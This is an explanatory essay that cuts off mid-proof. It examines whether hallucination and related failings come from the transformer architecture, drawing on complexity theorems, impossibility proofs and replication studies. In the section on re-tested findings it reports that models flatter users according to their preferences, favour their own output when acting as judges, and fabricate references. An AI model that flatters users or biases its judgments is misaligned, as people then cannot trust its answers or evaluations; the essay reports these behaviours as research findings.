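# Are hallucination, missing memory and weak explainability built into foundation models, and should the models be treated as components?

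## How a language model works and what surrounds it in a product

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The most familiar kind is the language model, which takes in text and produces text, and is the core of chat products such as ChatGPT. Language models have well-known failings, and people disagree about whether they come from how the network is built or from something its makers could change. Understanding that disagreement requires knowing how a question leads to an answer and what each part of the product does.

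### One question, step by step

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Researchers call this kind of error, a plausible falsehood stated with confidence, a hallucination.

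To produce those dates, software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token with a long row of numbers. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses a list of 50,257 tokens. Its smallest version, rebuilt from scratch in *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), uses 768 numbers per token.

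The rows of numbers then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. The first, attention, adds information from earlier tokens to each token's row. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each row. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. This way, information about the name in the question can reach the end of the question, where the answer starts. The second part, a feed-forward network, transforms each token's row separately.

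A model's architecture fixes its number of layers. The small GPT-2 has 12. The model that DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 40, although most tokens of the user's prompt go through only the first 20 in full. A hard question gets no more layers than an easy one. A model does more calculation with the same layers by producing more text, as reasoning systems do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers train these systems to write out intermediate steps before the final answer.

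After the last layer the model has a score, z, for every token on the list. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j.

If the list held only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Ordinary software then picks one token, usually by a weighted draw. Before the formula is applied, the scores are divided by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the highest-scoring token is more likely to be picked.

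The system adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the procedure for the next one. At each step, the model supplies only P(next token | all tokens so far, θ), where θ stands for the numbers set by training. If the probabilities for the day of Kalai's birth are spread thinly over many candidates, three draws can easily give three different days without any change in the model. Once a draw has produced "03", every later step takes "03" as given, and no step checks it against a register of births.

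### What stays and what goes

The numbers written as θ are the model's parameters, or weights. The small GPT-2 has 124 million of them, and the main network of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion. *Breaking the Boundaries of Long-Context LLM Inference* (2025) describes a model that needs all its parameters for every token it generates. Many newer models use only some of theirs for each token. DeepSeek's has a "mixture of experts" design, in which a routing step selects parts of the network for each token, and it uses 16 billion parameters per generated token. In both kinds of model, the parameters normally stay fixed during use, so users' questions don't change them.

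The context window is the text the model can use to produce the next token: the question, the conversation so far, and anything else the product adds. Its maximum length is 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 and one million in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Something the user told the model last week can affect today's answer only if it is in this window or someone has since retrained the model on it.

A token can draw only on what precedes it, so the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when new ones arrive, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets out formally. The software therefore computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache, which avoids running the whole text through all the layers again for each new token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) distinguishes the cache, which holds numbers derived from the context,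 from the learned weights. The cache grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek has reduced the main part of it to 890 bytes per token, or a little under a gigabyte for a full context window.

The cache often remains for a while after the answer is complete. DeepSeek keeps one part of it for a few minutes and the larger part for at least 72 hours. This is still not a memory of the user, because the system uses the stored cache only when a later request begins with the same text, and then only to avoid computing roughly the same results again.

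When the model drew the day of the month, it had a probability for every possible day, and a nearly even spread would have been a sign that it was guessing. The user sees only "03". Unless the operator has arranged to save the probabilities, they are lost, so a wild guess and a near certainty look the same in the transcript.

### Where the parameters come from

Pretraining comes first, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as often the stage that needs the most data and computing. Developers start with random parameters and a huge body of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training software calculates a penalty that is larger the less probable the model had made the token that actually came next (usually minus the logarithm of that probability). An optimisation procedure then shifts all the parameters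 slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. DeepSeek repeated this over 45 trillion tokens of text and images for V4.1-Flash. The result is a base model, which approximates the distribution of the material it was trained on. Truth affects training only indirectly, to the extent that the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues reject the inference that the model is a glorified autocomplete and that its errors follow from working word by word. They point out that any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word predictions, and that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

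Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the training on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely; the scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic test. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a longer sequence. The company first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning for each. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities on text the single model had generated, a technique called on-policy distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training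 and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from model size. Post-training also matters for the birthday question, because developers can use it to encourage or discourage "I don't know" as an answer.

### The model and the system around it

People use a language model as part of a larger system. The same report gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. When someone types the birthday question into such a product, the product puts the operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the question. It may add notes it stored after earlier conversations. It may also run a web search and paste the results into the context window, so that the model can copy the date from a page instead of relying on its parameters. Other tools may do arithmetic or run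 code. A filter may block the question or the answer, and a log may record both.

Instructions, notes and search results all reach the model as tokens in its context window. Filters and logs work outside that window, and the model may receive no sign that they exist. *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adds another outside component, a verifier, which checks an answer against stated requirements before the user gets it. The verifier can be a person, another model or a conventional program.

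European law distinguishes between models and systems. The European Union's 2024 AI Act places different duties on providers of general-purpose models and providers of high-risk systems. Recital 97, part of the law's explanatory preamble, describes models as "essential components of AI systems" which "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need further components to become systems, but an addition as small as a user interface, the recital's example, can be enough. According to the European Commission, AI agents, which are products that carry out tasks with some independence, typically contain at least one general-purpose model and usually count as systems because they have some form of interface.

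The recital does not settle where the model ends, and the Act defines only general-purpose AI models, not AI models in general. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, traces most official definitions to the OECD, whose own usage has changed. In 2019 the OECD's experts used "model" for a representation of the outside world that an AI system could consult. A separate part, the "operational logic", turned inputs into outputs. In 2022 the OECD merged the two under the name "AI model". Its text still described a representation, but its diagram put the model where the operational logic had been. By 2024 the term covered almost any function from inputs to outputs.

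Sun and colleagues trace the drift in the meaning of "model" to changes in the technology. In older designs, a model of the world predicted what an action would lead to, and a separate component chose the action. A language model does both jobs, and after post-training it is no longer even a faithful representation of its training text. Company documents show the same drift. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, and Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filters that belong to the product.

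Their own proposal is narrow and easy to apply. A model consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside, and the configuration that connects these to any other parts. The table follows their sorting and adds a column for how long each item lasts.

| Item | How long it lasts | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
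| Parameters and architecture | Until developers retrain or replace the model | Model |
| The user's question | As long as it stays in the context window | Neither; it is data passing through |
| Intermediate results, including cached keys and values | Seconds to days, depending on the service | Neither; they are by-products of a calculation |
| Stored system prompt | Until the operator edits it | System |
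| Document database for search | Until the operator deletes it | System |
| Notes from earlier conversations | Until the user or operator deletes them | System |
| Input and output filters | Until the operator changes them | System, though a filter with trained parameters may itself contain a model |

Two of their cases show why the distinction between a model and the system around it matters. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority barred ChatGPT over the personal data behind the underlying model, and lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. The remedy changed the system, but the data may have remained embedded in the model's parameters, and a notice on a website cannot remove it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers rather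 than the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce the material.

The boundary between the model and the parts around it may also move. Lu and colleagues expect foundation models to absorb most of those parts over time, perhaps until a single very large model does nearly everything. Written-out reasoning is one example, since developers now train models to produce it. The change from model cards to system cards suggests that products are also gaining parts around the model. A claim that "the model" cannot do something should therefore be dated and should state what counts as the model.

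### The three complaints

*Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026), a critical essay about people who turn to chatbots for personal advice, brings together three complaints about language models that usually appear separately. The first is that a model makes things up, because it must always produce a likely continuation even where the supporting data are thin, and its answer includes no record of where a claim came from. The second is that it keeps nothing between sessions. The third is that nobody can give a precise causal account of why it produced one answer and not another, so any reasons offered, including the model's own, are composed after the fact.

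Bertina and Shakeri present hallucination as a direct consequence of the architecture. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) goes further and treats it as a limit of the transformer that neither larger models nor engineering patches can remove. Kalai and colleagues instead attribute it to the statistics of learning from text and to tests that reward guessing, and their analysis does not depend on the transformer. On missing memory, Bertina and Shakeri grant that a product can use databases and logs to keep information that its model does not retain. Many engineers conclude from hallucination, missing memory and weak explainability alike that the model should be one part of a larger system, in which other parts supply the sources, the memory and the checks.

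## What it means to call a failure architectural

Bertina and Shakeri attribute hallucination to the architecture, while Kalai and colleagues attribute it to statistics and scoring. In effect, they disagree about which repairs could work. Better training will not help if the architecture is at fault, but different training could stop the same network from hallucinating if the scoring is at fault. "Architectural" therefore needs a definition strict enough that evidence could show a failure is not architectural.

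The architecture of a model is its fixed wiring: which computations are possible, and in what order, whatever values training gives the parameters. A failure is architectural if no parameter values would remove it. Write f(θ, x) for the output that the wiring produces from an input x with parameters θ, and y(x) for the correct output. The failure is architectural if there is some ε > 0 such that

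P( f(θ, x) ≠ y(x) ) ≥ ε for every θ,

where x is a random input from the task. The demanding part is "for every θ". Someone who finds a hundred trained models that fail has checked the inequality for a hundred values of θ.

A claim of this kind also has to state which model sizes it covers and how the model is run. Strictly, adding one layer to GPT-2 makes it a different architecture, so a claim about "the transformer" has to hold at every size. And f could mean one pass through the layers, which produces one token, or a long run in which the model reads back what it has written, and the two have very different limits.

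People sometimes use "architectural" more loosely, for failures where good parameter values exist but training rarely finds them. Such failures depend on both the architecture and the training, so changing either might help.

### Five sources and a test for each

A failure can come from at least five places. Each can be tested by changing it, holding the other four fixed, and seeing whether the failure goes away.

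| Source | What is wrong | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on any learner | The training data do not contain the answer | Add the missing information, or give the same data to a quite different kind of learner |
| Architecture | No parameter values give the right output | Change the wiring, for example by adding a layer, and repeat the same training |
| Pretraining objective | Predicting the next token of this text does not reward the ability | Keep the network and the facts; change the prediction task or the way the text presents the facts |
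| Post-training and scoring | Later training rewards the wrong behaviour | Start from the same base model and change the examples, ratings or rewards |
| Operation | The operator runs a capable model badly | Leave the parameters alone; change the instructions, the documents supplied or the room for written reasoning |

If Kalai's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, no learner of any design can do better than guess, with odds of about 1 in 365. Some impossibility proofs about hallucination start from gaps like this one. But a learner without the date could still answer "I don't know," so missing data alone don't explain a confident answer. One proposed explanation is that tests reward guessing, which would put the cause of that confidence in the fourth row.

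Operation is the easiest source of failure to test because the test requires no training. *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026) reports on a study by Google Research and the Technion, which found that the two models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts tested but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. With extra reasoning, models recovered up to 65% of the facts they could not recall directly. An engineer who saw only the direct answers would have concluded that the facts were missing and bought a bigger model or a search system.

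Testing the pretraining row requires training models, which is practical mainly with small models and invented data. *You Fed The AI Your Data, So Why Won't It Answer?* (Hex-ko, 2026), a blog summary, describes a 2023 experiment with made-up biographies. The models answered questions poorly when each fact appeared in a single phrasing, but accuracy rose when the researchers added paraphrases and reordered versions. The facts were the same, so the failure had come from how the text presented them. A plausible reason is that next-token prediction allows a model to score well on a sentence that never varies by memorising it word for word, without storing the fact in a form it can use to answer questions. The models still failed on questions that ran in the opposite direction from the training text, so changing the text was not enough for those.

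More than one change can fix the same failure. A task may become solvable either if developers add a layer or if the operator lets the model write notes. The failure then has no single cause, and we can only list the changes that work and what each requires. This is true of the best-understood limits of transformers.

### A proven limit on depth

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, compare a transformer with a circuit, a network of simple gates whose inputs and outputs are ones and zeros. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Their circuits use threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are 1. For example, a gate might output 1 if at least three of its inputs are 1. TC0 is the class of problems these circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster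 than a fixed power of the input length and the depth stays the same however long the input gets.

A transformer fits that description well. Within a layer, the calculations for all tokens can run at the same time, and threshold gates can perform attention's weighted sums in a fixed number of steps. The number of layers does not grow with the prompt, so the whole pass has constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a single pass through any such transformer stays within TC0, provided that its numbers use on the order of log n bits. Some earlier proofs concluded that transformers can carry out any computation, but they assumed infinitely precise numbers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey of such results, states that infinite precision would break the bound and calls that assumption unrealistic.

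Some ordinary problems probably lie outside TC0, including solving a system of linear equations and deciding whether a given grammar can generate a given sentence. This depends on a conjecture about complexity classes that most theorists believed, but nobody had proved, when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote. They add that the result holds only for large enough inputs, but don't say how large, so a real model may solve every system of equations its users type in. Their setup also excludes models that read their own earlier output, as models in chat products do.

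The limit may not be specific to transformers. Developers chose the transformer because its calculations run in parallel, which makes training on enormous amounts of text affordable. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel architecture will face similar limits.

### Two lookups in a row

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, study a task closer to everyday use. A prompt lists people's mothers ("the mother of John is Helen") and then people's professions ("Helen is a doctor"), and asks for the profession of John's mother. This takes two lookups, and the second cannot start until the first has produced Helen. Mathematicians call it function composition. A single attention layer cannot do it reliably once

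n log n > H(d + 1)p,

where n is the number of names in each list and the logarithm has base 2. H is the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism within one layer. Each head produces d numbers per token, with p bits per number.

The proof treats the layer as a conversation among three people. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier knows the name in the question. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Suppose Grace tells Xavier that the mother is Helen. Xavier still needs Helen's profession from Faye's list, but Faye doesn't know whose profession he needs, so she must send the whole list to be safe. There are n to the power n possible lists, so this takes n log n bits.

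Attention limits Faye to a much shorter message. Each head only adds up contributions from the tokens, so it passes on Faye's part of the prompt as d subtotals plus one more number for the normalisation. With H heads and p bits per number, the message is H(d + 1)p bits long. If that is too short to distinguish all the lists Faye could hold, two different lists must produce the same message. The layer then gives the same answer for both lists, and for some question that answer is wrong for one of them.

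A layer of the small GPT-2 has 12 heads with 64 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, the envelope holds 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits. A list of 1,000 names needs about 10,000 bits, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate. A list of 2,000 needs about 21,900, which leaves a shortfall R of about 9,450 bits. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of R/(3n log n), or about 14%, averaged over random lists and questions. But a prompt that long would not fit in GPT-2's context window, and the calculation covers only one of the model's 12 layers.

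Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only one layer. They suspect that deeper models share the weakness, but for those they rely on conjectures, as Merrill and Sabharwal do. They still present failures of composition as a root cause of hallucination, and open with a model that got the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father wrong although the prompt gave the father's name and date of birth. The theorem is relevant to that kind of error, in which a model has the facts and fails to combine them, but not to errors about a date that was never in the data. It also shows only that the layer cannot always give the correct answer, not that it must give a false one when it fails.

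*Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for one layer of a state-space model, a rival to the transformer that reads text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size. This proof is a theoretical version of the architecture test in the table. The failure remains when the architecture changes, so the transformer's particular design cannot be the whole explanation.

### How written steps lift the limit

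A prompt adapted from one of Peng and colleagues' examples illustrates the limit: "London is in the UK. Alan Turing was born in London. In which country was Turing born?" The layer forms its query from the current token's numbers, which at the end of the question can reflect "Turing" and "born". That query can find the second sentence and fetch "London". But the layer needs a query made from "London" to find the first sentence, and it had not yet fetched "London" when it formed its query.

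A second layer does have "London", because the first layer has added it to the row of numbers, so two layers can answer the question. One layer can also answer it, with the same parameters and wiring as before, if the model first writes "Turing was born in London". On the next pass, the current token is "London". Its query matches "London is in the UK", and the model can write "UK".

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a version of this for longer chains, without relying on any conjecture. For a chain of L lookups, a small network with L + 1 layers is enough, and so is a single layer that writes out L steps. With L layers and no written steps, the network has to grow as a power of the prompt length. The proof depends on the rule that a token can draw only on earlier tokens, and changing that rule changes the limit. In an encoder, a transformer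 whose tokens can also draw on later ones, on the order of log L layers is enough.

At realistic sizes, though, the bound rules out almost nothing. For two layers and a million-token prompt, it excludes only networks in which heads × numbers per head × bits is about 1. In a layer of GPT-2, that product is more than 12,000. The theorem proves that a limit exists, but experiments are needed to find where it begins to matter.

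*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments on small transformers, mostly with four layers, trained on problems equivalent to following a series of shuffles. In the hardest version, each shuffle is one of 60 rearrangements of five objects, and the model has to name the combined result of 8 to 128 shuffles, which a guess gets right one time in 60. Models that had learned to write down the running result after each shuffle solved series of every length. When the researchers erased those notes before the model answered, or replaced them with filler, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Other models, which had learned to answer at once, solved short series but failed on longer ones. Models with more layers could handle longer series before failing.

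In the same experiments, He and colleagues post-trained models with three kinds of reinforcement learning, and each resulting model fell back to guessing when its notes disappeared. Their theorem explains why this happens. However developers train a model, any fixed number of passes is still a circuit of constant depth, and only a chain of steps that grows with the problem can exceed that limit. Training can therefore teach a model to write better notes, but it cannot increase the depth of a single pass.

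They also erased the reasoning of openly available models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did. The drop from erasing the reasoning is weaker evidence of an architectural limit than the shuffle experiments. Nobody knows how well a model could do on these problems in a single pass, and a model that has learned to answer after long reasoning might do worse without it for reasons unrelated to depth.

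*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) points out that a transformer can in principle carry out any computation if it has enough room to write out intermediate steps. Those steps take time and cost money. Peng and colleagues prove that, for a long enough chain of lookups, the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of names. The proven limit therefore applies to a model that answers in one pass, and it returns when an operator switches off written reasoning to save money.

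### Published failures, tested again

Most published claims about what language models cannot do come without a proof. Researchers find a failure in the models available at the time, and readers take it for a property of the technology. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested how well such claims hold up by repeating the original setups of 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend for each finding to estimate how much of the original effect remained by the end of that period, and classed the finding as expired if a fifth or less was left.

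By that measure, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight (16%) had persisted and three (6%) had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings concerned failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, getting arithmetic wrong in unusual number bases, missing a fact in the middle of a long text, and dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article on the study, that expired findings lasted an average of about 16 months after publication. The shortest-lived finding, that models overthink simple arithmetic, lasted six weeks.

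Fabricated references are the most striking case. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and tried to trace all 636 works cited. According to *Science at LLM Speed*, 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invent references, though some still do. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, interprets the results as showing that the best current models fabricate few or no references.

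This is strong evidence against the claim that transformers must fabricate references at anything like the 2023 rate. An architectural claim covers every setting of the parameters, so one transformer that cites correctly under the same conditions refutes it. The refutation does not extend to every kind of hallucination. Queen and Zou list invented software package names and errors in specialised fields among the findings that have weakened but still hold.

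They put three further findings in that group under the label "structural limits", two of which matter here. The first is the reversal curse, the failure to turn a learned fact around. For example, a model that has learned who a certain actor's mother is may be unable to say who that woman's son is. The second is failure on two-hop questions, like the one about Turing's country, which require using one fact to find the next. "Structural" is a fair guess about both failures, but nobody has proved that the architecture causes them, even where they persist. None of the depth theorems covers the reversal curse, and a model with dozens of layers has room for two lookups in a single pass. *Challenging AI Paper Claims with Practical Replication*, a critical blog post, uses the reversal-curse paper as an example of a supposedly fundamental limit that came from a flawed experimental setup. But reversed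 questions also failed under controlled conditions in the biographies experiment, which is a reason not to dismiss the curse that quickly.

The persistence of a failure is poor evidence that the architecture causes it. Developers train on similar text with similar methods, so a failure common to all 20 models may come from the text or the methods instead. The three findings that grew stronger are that models used as judges prefer their own output, that models give praise that follows the user's preferences, and that models asked for random numbers produce unevenly distributed ones. Post-training seems a more likely cause than architecture for at least the first two.

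Re-testing also cannot show why a failure went away. A model from September 2026 differs from GPT-3.5 in size, training text, post-training and often architecture, and it may write pages of reasoning before it answers. Any of these differences could have ended the fake citations. For the five of nine reasoning findings that no longer hold, written reasoning is an obvious possible cause, given what happened when He and colleagues erased it. To test this, someone would have to run the new models with and without written reasoning.

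Undated claims about language models are risky because the models change quickly. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models and found that the median age of the tested model at publication was 474 days. In 2026, more than two thirds of the comparisons used models at least a year old. Turner cites an April 2026 article which concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain examination questions, but which had tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) proposes the term "claim currency" for how well a conclusion holds after models and products change, and adds that claims age at different rates. A ranking of models may be out of date after one release, while a finding about students' trust can last for years. A theorem about one pass through a transformer stays true, but it no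 longer describes a product once the operator lets the model write out its steps.

### How seldom anyone isolates the cause

Developers can determine the effect of a change more easily than outsiders can, because they can train two versions of a model that differ in one respect. They seldom report doing so. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, randomly sampled 40 technical reports on openly available models and listed every architectural or training feature presented as new. Twelve reports presented none, and the other 28 presented 73 in total.

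| Evidence in the report | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with and without the feature, at the same model size, data and amount of training | 19 | 26% |
| Comparison in which other things changed too | 20 | 27% |
| No comparison | 34 | 47% |

Only four of the 28 reports tested all their claims in a controlled way. None of the 26 reports from 2024 onward mentioned more than one training run or reported how much results varied across runs, so readers cannot tell how much of a difference was luck. Only one of the 40 reports disclosed its data mixture, number of training tokens and computing budget.

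These figures also have weaknesses. Language models coded the reports, and although a script confirmed that every quotation existed, no human had checked the coding. Two models from different companies agreed only moderately on how well the claims in the reports had been tested, and a third model settled the disagreements. The sample also leaves out models whose documentation doesn't link to a paper, which are probably the worst documented. Türkoğlu notes that an untested claim may still be true. But in earlier work, other researchers tried many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared implementation, and most brought no improvement.

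The claims in the sample are about features that make models better, but the same reasoning applies to failures. A report that does not isolate what raised a model's score also cannot show what stopped the model inventing references. Türkoğlu's data provide some indirect evidence. Of the 48 language-model architectures added in 2025 to a widely used code library, 39 took at least two of their three core blocks from an existing model, most often Meta's Llama. Core architecture that changes this little is unlikely to explain failures that disappear this fast, which points towards data, training and operation. This evidence is weak because part of the borrowing reflects how the library's programmers write code, and a two-line change can greatly affect training.

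Controlled comparisons are possible even for large models. The report on OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, made four claims about the model's design and training and backed each with a controlled comparison. One claim was that "shared experts", a component other developers had adopted, did not help. Outsiders cannot run such comparisons on a closed model such as GPT-6.1 Sol. They can vary the instructions, the documents and, where the company allows it, the amount of reasoning, but this tests only the model's operation. Their claims about the architecture of closed models have to rest on proofs and on experiments with smaller, open models.

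## Fabrication: what the impossibility proofs show

Several papers offer proofs that language models must hallucinate. The proofs differ in how they define hallucination and in which answers they allow a model to give, and the strength of their conclusions depends mostly on those choices.

### What counts as a hallucination

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chat products what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the products answered "I don't know". A hallucination is a plausible falsehood stated with confidence, so "I don't know" is never a hallucination, even when it is unhelpful.

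Not every wrong answer counts as a hallucination either. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that when a rule would have given the right answer, as with a sum, people often call the mistake a reasoning error. They study arbitrary facts that no rule can supply, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. The distinction is not firm, since the *Nature* paper treats miscounted letters as hallucinations too. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, also excludes outdated knowledge. A model that gives Chang'an as the capital of China has learned something that used to be true, and it needs newer data.

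A model can also misreport a document that the user supplies, which researchers call unfaithfulness or closed-domain hallucination. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) follows the usual division into intrinsic errors, which contradict the document, and extrinsic errors, which the document cannot confirm. An extrinsic error may be true, as when a summary adds a correct birthday that the article never mentioned. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why models must be unfaithful, because software that can check answers against the document can discard the unfaithful ones. The theorems below mainly concern falsehoods that a model produces with no document to check against.

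### A wrong answer for every program

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove the most general theorem, using a method that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. Number every possible prompt, and number every model in some collection. The collection can be infinite, as long as a program could list its members. A model at each stage of its training counts as a separate entry, so further training only moves it to another row. Now write down what each model answers to each prompt. Here is an invented corner of such a table:

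| | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **red** | blue | red |
| Model 1 | green | **green** | blue |
| Model 2 | blue | red | **blue** |
| Truth, as the proof defines it | green | red | red |

The proof uses a diagonal argument to define the true answer to each prompt. The true answer to prompt 0 differs from model 0's answer, the true answer to prompt 1 differs from model 1's, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one prompt. If the true answer to each prompt instead differs from the answers of all models up to and including that number, every model is wrong about infinitely many prompts. Model 2, for example, is wrong about prompt 2 and every later prompt.

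The argument depends only on a model's answers, so it holds for every architecture, training method and style of prompting. It applies to any program that always finishes with an answer, including a language model combined with a search engine, a database and a checker. The theorem is therefore no more a reason to give up on language models than to give up on the systems that are supposed to repair them.

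But this proof makes strong assumptions. It defines the truth as whatever makes the models wrong, and there is no reason to think real facts about birthdays or court cases follow that pattern. It also assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" normally counts as a hallucination. Bowen Xu objects to both assumptions. He adds that real prompts and answers have limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and a large enough training set could in principle contain them all.

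The most serious objection concerns abstention. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, yet by Xu and colleagues' definition it hallucinates whenever the correct output is anything else. They proved that no program can answer every conceivable question correctly. This limit applies to any learner, but it does not show that a program has to make things up.

### Infinitely many failures that users almost never meet

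Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by showing that there is a single ground truth on which every computable model fails. They then ask how often anyone would encounter these failures.

An infinite set of prompts can have a very small probability. Suppose users ask prompt 1 half the time, prompt 2 a quarter of the time, prompt 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every prompt after the twentieth fails on infinitely many prompts, but on only about one in a million of the questions users ask.

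Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the truth is and however users choose their prompts. This requires enough training examples, all with acceptable answers. Their proof uses a "rote memorizer", which stores every training prompt with its answer and returns an empty string for anything else. Prompts beyond some length are so rare that they hardly affect the probability. There are only finitely many shorter prompts, so a large enough training set will cover nearly everything users ask.

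For an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, and prompts of up to 20 characters, Suzuki and colleagues' formula requires more than 10^30 examples, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on about 4.5 × 10^13 tokens. They know this much data is impractical and do not propose building the memorizer. They use it to show that when a real model hallucinates often, the diagonal argument is not the explanation, and the cause must be in the data or the algorithm.

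Their proof also assumes that users' prompts follow the same distribution as the training prompts. Bowen Xu rejects this assumption for any system that has to work in the real world, where the future may not resemble the past. A learner that generalises from past cases will sometimes be wrong, so he concludes that some hallucination is inevitable. He concedes that such a system could say "I don't know", but he wants it to answer more than what it has memorised. For example, a system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. This is a good reason to accept some risk of error, but it doesn't prove that a model must present its guesses as facts.

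### Why good prediction leads to invented birthdays

The theorems in the *Nature* paper are more useful in practice, because they give a rate and identify the facts at risk. Kalai and colleagues treat a model as a probability distribution over plausible texts. Each text is either valid or an error, and "I don't know" is valid. They assume that the training text contains no errors, so bad data cannot explain the result.

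They compare writing valid text with recognising it. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn the way the training text was, and the other half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each item as valid or not. Any language model can take this test. Software looks up the probability the model gives to a text, and accepts the text if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

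err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the share of test items it mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts. The term δ measures calibration, explained below. Erroneous texts usually far outnumber valid ones, so |V|/|E| is small. If δ is also small, the model's rate of writing errors is at least about twice its rate of mislabeling test items.

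The proof covers the two ways of mislabelling a text separately. In the first, the model accepts a false text. That text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much.

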